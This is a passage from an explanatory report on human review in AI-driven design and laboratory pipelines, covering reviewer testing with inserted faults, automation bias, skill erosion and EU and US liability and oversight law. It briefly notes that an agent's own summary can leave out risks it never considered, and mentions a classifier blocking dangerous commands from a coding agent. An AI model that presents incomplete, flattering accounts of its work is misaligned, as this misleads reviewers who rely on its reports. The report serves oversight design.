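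Reducing the number of alarms doesn't necessarily help people find the fault. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a simulated compressor failure at an ethylene plant, handled by 11 of the plant's operators. During the shutdown, a valve shown as closed on the display was actually open. Cutting the alarms from about 250 to about 5 made the work feel much easier, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas before the operators found the valve. Automating the routine part of the shutdown, which reduced the operators' actions from about 120 to 8, lowered both the workload and the amount of gas burned. People who run self-driving laboratories should therefore automate the standard response to a fault as well as filter the alarms, so that staff have time to work out what is wrong.

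### Losing the skill

A reviewer who never designs parts or runs reactions will gradually lose the knowledge needed to criticise them. The best-known recent figures on this loss of skill come from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

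The six-point drop in colonoscopy can't be applied to chemists, because colonoscopy depends on manual and visual skill, while reviewing a synthesis takes mostly knowledge and arithmetic. Bainbridge's argument applies to both, though. She points out that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, using skills the next generation would never acquire. The first engineers to review a pipeline's designs will likewise have spent years designing parts themselves.

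### What the reviewer should see

To find a fault in ten minutes, a reviewer needs the facts that would reveal it. For the pump bracket, one page could show:

| Item | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, including any that nobody checked | 400 newtons, under 1 mm of bending; vibration not analysed | a missing load |
| Load path | a drawing of how the weight passes through the arm and plate to each bolt | one thin section that carries everything |
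| Margins with their uncertainty | 163 megapascals, give or take 10, against a limit of 201 | a pass that is too close to call |
| Differences from a proven design | arm 30 mm longer and plate 2 mm thinner than the tested bracket | a design outside the tested family |
| Unresolved warnings | stress at one bolt hole still rising on the finest mesh | a result that nobody should trust |

A chemist reviewing the dye synthesis needs different information:

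| Item | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 10 millimoles of reagent in 5 millilitres | a misplaced decimal point or a stock solution treated as pure |
| Heat release | up to 96 °C if cooling fails, against a 24-hour limit of 130 °C, and whether anyone measured these values | a narrow gap or a guess |
| Incompatibilities | everything that shares a vessel, tube or waste bottle | an acid going into the wrong waste |
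| Scale | this batch and the largest one run so far | an increase that needs new measurements |
| Stop conditions | heater off at 85 °C, with stirring and cooling still on | a stop that makes the reaction more dangerous |

These lists are based on known kinds of failure, such as those at Sleipner and T2, not on trials of different review pages, so operators should test them with the inserted faults described below.

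Many pipelines will instead offer a summary written by the agent that made the design. For this bracket, it might read "meets all requirements, with stress 19% below the limit". That is accurate, but it would also be accurate for a bracket that cracks from vibration on a running pump. If the agent never considered vibration, its summary won't mention it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people tend to accept detailed, authoritative descriptions generated by software. It also warns that one wrong link can lead the system to choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. The paper argues these points about software review without measuring them, but they apply just as well to brackets. Ordinary code should fill in the page directly from the requirements, simulation output and signed instructions. If the agent's summary appears at all, it should come after the reviewer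 has made an initial decision.

Background knowledge also helps. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), AI assistance improved testers' overall accuracy at finding defects in video games. Wrong AI descriptions lowered their accuracy, but detailed background information offset part of the harm. AI explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A formula that lets an engineer check a stress value by hand in a minute is therefore probably more useful than a page of reasoning.

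### Measuring whether a checkpoint works

The operator can measure a reviewer's performance by adding designs with known faults to the queue. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Their software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, reveals the test to the screener immediately afterwards, and tracks each screener's score.

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 inserted faults. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but 20 is a small number. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible rates:

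limits = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (0.8), n is the number of faults (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is (0.896 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 58% to 92%. In the earlier example, where reviewing every bracket left 0.4 faulty ones a day, the true figure could be from about 0.16 to 0.84. Catching 160 of 200 faults would narrow the range for the catch rate to 74% to 85%, but inserting 200 faults at two a day takes 100 working days.

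The operator should also record false alarms, meaning designs the reviewer rejects that later prove sound, because a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting every design. Comparing the two rates helps to explain a decline in catches. If both fall, the reviewer has probably become reluctant to report a fault, as people do when faults are rare. If only the catch rate falls, the reviewer can no longer tell good designs from bad and needs better information or training.

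Time per decision is a useful warning sign. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on every design, however complicated, is probably not checking the load path. The operator should also spread the inserted faults evenly across the day to measure whether reviewers miss more of them late in a shift. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 in the first half of their shifts and 14 of 20 in the second may be getting tired, but a gap at least this large would turn up almost one time in four even if their true rate never changed. More tests would show whether the decline is real, and the operator can lengthen breaks in the meantime with little loss.

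Inserted faults can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones, and added extra trials that contained a target and were followed by feedback. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in an earlier experiment with two possible targets, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. If an operator inserts only misplaced bolt holes, reviewers may get better at finding only that fault. The inserted faults should therefore include missing loads, wrong units and unsuitable materials, and the mix should change regularly. Each should be a fault that passes the automatic checks, because reviewers never see the faults those checks catch.

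Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. Telling reviewers in advance that some faults are tests, and identifying each one afterwards, should reduce this loss of trust. It is better not to also confirm every correct approval. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every trial made people more inclined to answer that no target was present, perhaps because it kept reminding them how rare targets were.

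The test files must never reach a machine. They should have no valid signature, so the controller will refuse them even if the reviewer approves them.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reasonable evidence supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 for students). That loss is far smaller than in Dratsch's experiment, but the tasks differed, so the order of the steps may explain only part of the difference. An engineer reviewing a bracket could write down the most likely way it will fail before opening the simulation results. This takes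 a minute or two and leaves a record of whether the engineer thought about how the bracket could fail.

The evidence for using two reviewers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the problem of rare targets and another in which it didn't. If two people each miss 20% of faults independently, both miss 4%. But suppose 5% of faults are invisible to anyone reading the file, such as a load that nobody recorded. The share that both miss is then:

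0.05 + 0.95 × (0.15 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.074, or 7.4%

This is still a large improvement on 20%, but it doubles the cost, so it makes the most sense for designs that could kill someone. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's decision and ideally should have different expertise.

Limits on workload are sensible, although the alarm experiments support them better than research on automation bias does. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Reviewing designs is more active than watching a display, but fifty ten-minute reviews in a row would test anyone's concentration. An operator could start with half as many, mixed with other work, and increase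 the number only if the catch rate holds.

Authority to refuse a design without penalty has the least experimental support, but a checkpoint probably can't work without it. Engineers who lose a bonus when production stops have a reason not to look closely for errors. The operator should make rejecting a design as easy as approving it and protect reviewers whose refusals turn out to be mistaken. It should also record each time a manager overrules a reviewer, because even a reviewer who is good at catching errors can't stop them if managers routinely overturn the refusals.

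The evidence on practising without automation comes from process control. Frank and Kluge (2018, *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. Three quarters of them had a refresher a week later, and everyone repeated the task a week after that. Refreshers reduced mistakes, and practising the task itself worked best. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025, *What should I do now?*) found that a virtual-reality refresher led to fewer errors and faster responses among 24 trainee chemical technicians. They also note that the chemical industry has no standard for refreshers comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

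Both studies concern operating equipment, so the benefit for reviewing designs is a reasonable guess. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, an engineer might design and test one bracket a month without the agent, and a chemist might work out a hazard calculation from raw measurements and run the reaction in a vial. People will need more of this practice as the pipeline improves, because they will get less practice from real faults.

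### Where automatic checks beat people

Money is better spent on software than on human reviewers when a program can find the faults by measuring or adding up. In the coding-agent test described earlier, the automatic classifier also blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

Adding a person to a good automatic system doesn't always improve it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested people and an AI on marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Human-AI teams typically did no better than the AI alone on individual events, but teams that used a transparent AI as a quality-control step often did better on the total counts that matter to doctors. The paper also argues that people handle cases unlike the AI's training data better than the AI does.

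Human reviewers are more likely to catch faults that the software misses when it lacks the information to detect them, as with a missing requirement. They may also notice a wrong assumption that every program shares, but only if they know the subject well enough to question it.

An operator can test whether human review catches errors that automatic checks miss by giving the same 20 faults to the software and to a reviewer separately. Suppose the software catches 18 and the reviewer 16. The review is still useful if the reviewer caught the two faults that the software missed, because together they catch all 20. If the software also caught all 16 of the reviewer's faults, the review added nothing for this set. The operator should repeat the trial for each kind of fault, then take reviewers off the kinds where they add nothing and give them more time for the rest.

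## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that permits or bans manufacturing without human review. Separate rules cover the production machine, the AI system, the workplace and the finished product, so a properly certified mill can still cut a bracket that is too weak to sell legally. In the EU, several of these rules are changing at almost the same time:

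| Subject | Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production machines | Machinery Directive | apply until 19 January 2027 |
| Production machines | Machinery Regulation | apply from 20 January 2027 |
| Staff who use AI | AI Act, Article 4 | apply now |
| High-risk AI systems, including human oversight | AI Act, Chapter III | postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | additions to the Machinery Regulation | must apply by 2 August 2028 |
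| Safety of consumer products | General Product Safety Regulation | apply since 13 December 2024 |
| Compensation for defective products | revised Product Liability Directive | cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI in medicines manufacturing | Annex 22 | draft |

### The production machine

According to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, a company that sells a new machine in the EU must assess its hazards, show that it meets the essential safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation keeps this system. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the new rules apply to machines first sold on or after 20 January 2027, and the old rules apply to those first sold earlier. A European Parliament summary gives the starting date as 14 January, which was the date in the original text before it was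 corrected.

Both laws treat machines that work together under common control as a single machine. An operator who connects a robot, a mill and a measuring device may therefore become the legal manufacturer of the whole line, even if each machine arrived with its own CE mark. Both laws also exempt machinery built specially for research and temporary laboratory use. The exemption might cover an experimental synthesis robot, but probably not one that makes dye for customers year after year.

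The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) adds requirements for control systems that learn or act with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. An independent body must assess safety functions that rely on "self-evolving" machine learning. Whether that term covers a model that stopped learning before the sale is unclear, so anyone planning to sell a camera-based AI interlock should ask such a body early whether the rule applies.

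Changes to an old machine can also bring it under the new rules. ABB, which makes industrial robots, explains that a "substantial modification" turns a machine into a new one that needs a fresh assessment. Connecting an AI agent counts as a substantial modification only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk in a way that the manufacturer did not plan for and that requires new protective measures. Adding an agent that can only choose between approved programs, behind the existing fence and interlocks, probably doesn't count, but adding one that requires somebody to reprogram the safety controller might.

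The employer has separate duties to the people who work near the machine. For example, if equipment's safety depends on how it is installed, the EU's work equipment directive requires the employer to have a competent person inspect it before it is first used, even if it has a CE mark.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

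Article 14 requires human oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve every output; the closest it comes is requiring two people to confirm some biometric identifications. For a low-risk process, it might be enough to approve a campaign's limits and keep someone able to stop it. But approvals from a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

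These duties do not apply yet. The first were due on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the duties until it significantly changes that design. Pipeline software that gets a new language model every few months could lose this exemption quickly.

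Many design agents may never count as high-risk. Designing brackets is not on the list of sensitive uses. For products, the main question is whether the AI is a "safety component". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, placing AI inside a regulated product doesn't by itself give the AI a safety function. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for purposes such as automation, performance optimisation and quality control unrelated to safety, but it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. AI that sets the speed of a mill's spindle could therefore qualify if a wrong speed might throw a broken cutter at someone. An agent that only draws the bracket is not a component of the mill, and probably not of the bracket either, even though its mistakes can hurt people.

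Software that monitors the reviewers could face stricter rules than the agent they check, because the list of sensitive uses includes AI that evaluates workers' performance. An operator who tests reviewers by inserting known faults can avoid much of this uncertainty by calculating their catch rates with an ordinary formula instead of AI.

Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk level. The Omnibus softened this duty, and employers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

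Under the Omnibus, high-risk AI in machinery no longer has to meet Article 14 of the AI Act directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a machine maker should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

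Between January 2027 and the date the additions take effect, the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements apply on their own. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warned in May that while manufacturers wait for official standards, they still have to assess the risks using current technical standards and scientific knowledge.

### Medicines

EU inspectors have drafted rules for AI in medicines manufacturing, known as Annex 22 to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, has published the draft. The rules cover AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, but only static models, which don't change while in use. According to the European Medicines Agency's workshop notice *Good manufacturing practice*, the draft excluded generative AI and language models from these critical uses.

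The draft would allow generative models in less critical work if trained staff remained responsible for making sure the output was suitable. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the manufacturer would also have to monitor that person's performance, as with any other manual process. Inserting faults, as described in the previous section, would be one way to do this.

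None of this is binding yet, and the final version could well drop the exclusion of generative models. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed outright bans on particular technologies. At a workshop in June and July 2026, EMA asked experts whether technical safeguards could reliably control invented data, how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether some decisions were too critical for any combination of safeguards and oversight. According to ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors planned to send the Commission a final text by the end of 2026, but adoption is a separate step. *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from the software company IntuitionLabs, still treated the text as a draft in its 19 October update.

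Under EU law, a manufacturer cannot release a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person, someone with legally defined training and experience, certifies that it was made and checked properly. This requirement applies no matter how much of the earlier work software has done.

In April the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records. The company had also sold products without validating its manufacturing process. Its owner told inspectors she hadn't known about this legal requirement because it wasn't in the AI agent's output. The FDA said that if the company resumes production, any AI output it uses to comply with the manufacturing rules must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative"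 of its quality unit.

Inspectors also found insects, dirt and untested ingredients at the site, so AI was only one of its problems. The letter covers one company and mostly concerns AI-written documents. It doesn't settle whether a person must approve every setting an agent changes during a run. The EU draft differs mainly in restricting certain kinds of model, while the FDA accepts AI as an aid and holds the company responsible for reviewing its output. A cautious manufacturer could satisfy both by letting agents draft procedures, having the quality unit approve them, and using only tested, static models for decisions about individual batches. Manufacturing rules generally don't cover early research, so a pipeline could still use a generative model to propose molecules.

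### Aircraft parts

The bracket for an aircraft's control cable, one of the four cases discussed earlier, legally requires human approval. In the EU, the design must be approved before anyone can use it, and the design organisation must have someone independently verify the evidence that the design complies. After production, an authorised employee of the manufacturer signs a release certificate, EASA Form 1, to confirm that the part matches the approved design. An installer may fit some minor parts without this form, but not a part whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

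Software can prepare the evidence and fill in most of the form. The manufacturer still has to choose a signatory with suitable knowledge and experience, and give that person access to the evidence that supports the signature.

### Who is liable when a bracket fails

Suppose the pump bracket cracks from vibration after a month, and the pump falls on someone at home. An online shop sold the bracket in February 2027. One company printed it from a file supplied by a second company, which runs the design pipeline. The pipeline uses a third company's language model.

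The revised Product Liability Directive would apply if the bracket was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A bracket placed on the market earlier would come under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product. Each EU country has to write the new directive into its own law, so details may vary.

The injured person would have to prove that they suffered harm, that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It also covers "digital manufacturing files", which contain the information that automated equipment needs to make an object. The bracket's G-code would almost certainly qualify.

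The company that printed the bracket has the weakest position, and it could not defend itself by saying that nobody saw the design. It could escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, for example because the customer drilled another hole in the bracket. It could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the pipeline checked, and engineers have understood vibration for well over a century.

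The pipeline operator could also be liable, because the directive's introduction confirms that a business can be liable for a defective design file it supplies. The operator could try to show that its file was sound and that the printing company used a weaker metal. It might instead blame the printing company for leaving vibration out of the requirements. Courts have not yet decided how far that argument would help an operator who knew the bracket was for a pump. If the operator supplied only advice or a stress calculation, the directive might not apply, and the injured person would probably have to prove negligence under national law.

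A claim against the model's developer would be harder to win. The injured person would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the accident. The developer could reply that a general-purpose model can't be expected to produce safe brackets unaided, that it had instructed users to have an engineer check designs, and that nobody had asked the model to consider vibration. A court might find these arguments less convincing if the developer had advertised the model for unreviewed engineering. No court has settled whether one bad design makes a model defective, or whether a model counts as a component of an object it helped to design. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product remains responsible for that product.

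The shop can usually avoid liability under the directive by identifying the responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. This doesn't work if the shop imported the bracket from outside the EU, or if it sold the bracket under its own brand and so legally counts as the manufacturer. The buyer may also be entitled to a refund under ordinary sales law.

If several of these companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost. Their contracts can settle that division in advance but can't reduce the injured person's rights. The contracts should therefore specify who writes the requirements, who tests new families of bracket and who decides when a design falls outside those families. Each company should also name the employee who makes each of these decisions, so that investigators have someone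 to question.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover damage to the bracket itself or to property used only for work. A factory whose pump was destroyed would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. In the United States, product liability claims depend mostly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

### Records that make a failure traceable

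Records will matter more under the new directive. If the injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. An operator who can't explain how the bracket was designed and made would struggle to rebut either presumption.

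The product record described in the section on testing already links each bracket to its design, materials and measurements. For a legal claim, it should also show who decided what, and on what information:

| Record | What it could establish about the failed bracket |
|---|---|
| Requirements, with the author and date of each | whether anyone mentioned the running pump, and who left out vibration |
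| Model and software versions, with the prompts and outputs | which program chose the thin arm, and which other brackets it designed |
| Simulation inputs, including loads, fixings, mesh and material data | whether the simulation analysed the right problem |
| Approvals and refusals, with the page the reviewer saw | whether the reviewer had the facts needed to object |
| Changes to limits, with the old value, the reason and the approver | whether somebody widened the tested family to include this bracket |
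| Machine logs, including alarms, pauses and corrected commands | whether the printer made the bracket as instructed |
| Test results, including failures and repeats | whether a warning appeared before the sale |

In the Toronto campaign, a change to a limit bypassed the approval step. After an accident, a legal case could centre on a change like that.

The operator should save a language model's exact input and output as well as its name, so that an investigator can see what the model produced without running it again. The developer may change or withdraw the model, and the same prompt can produce a different design the next time.

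The legal minimum for keeping machine logs is much shorter than the period in which people can bring claims. Under the new directive, an injured person usually has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but no more than ten years after the product went on sale. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If an operator deletes the safety log after one year, as the Machinery Regulation may allow, it could lose its best defence for the remaining nine years. The operator should keep the records above for at least ten years after the last sale, plus enough time for a late claim to arrive, and restrict access to any records that identify individual reviewers.
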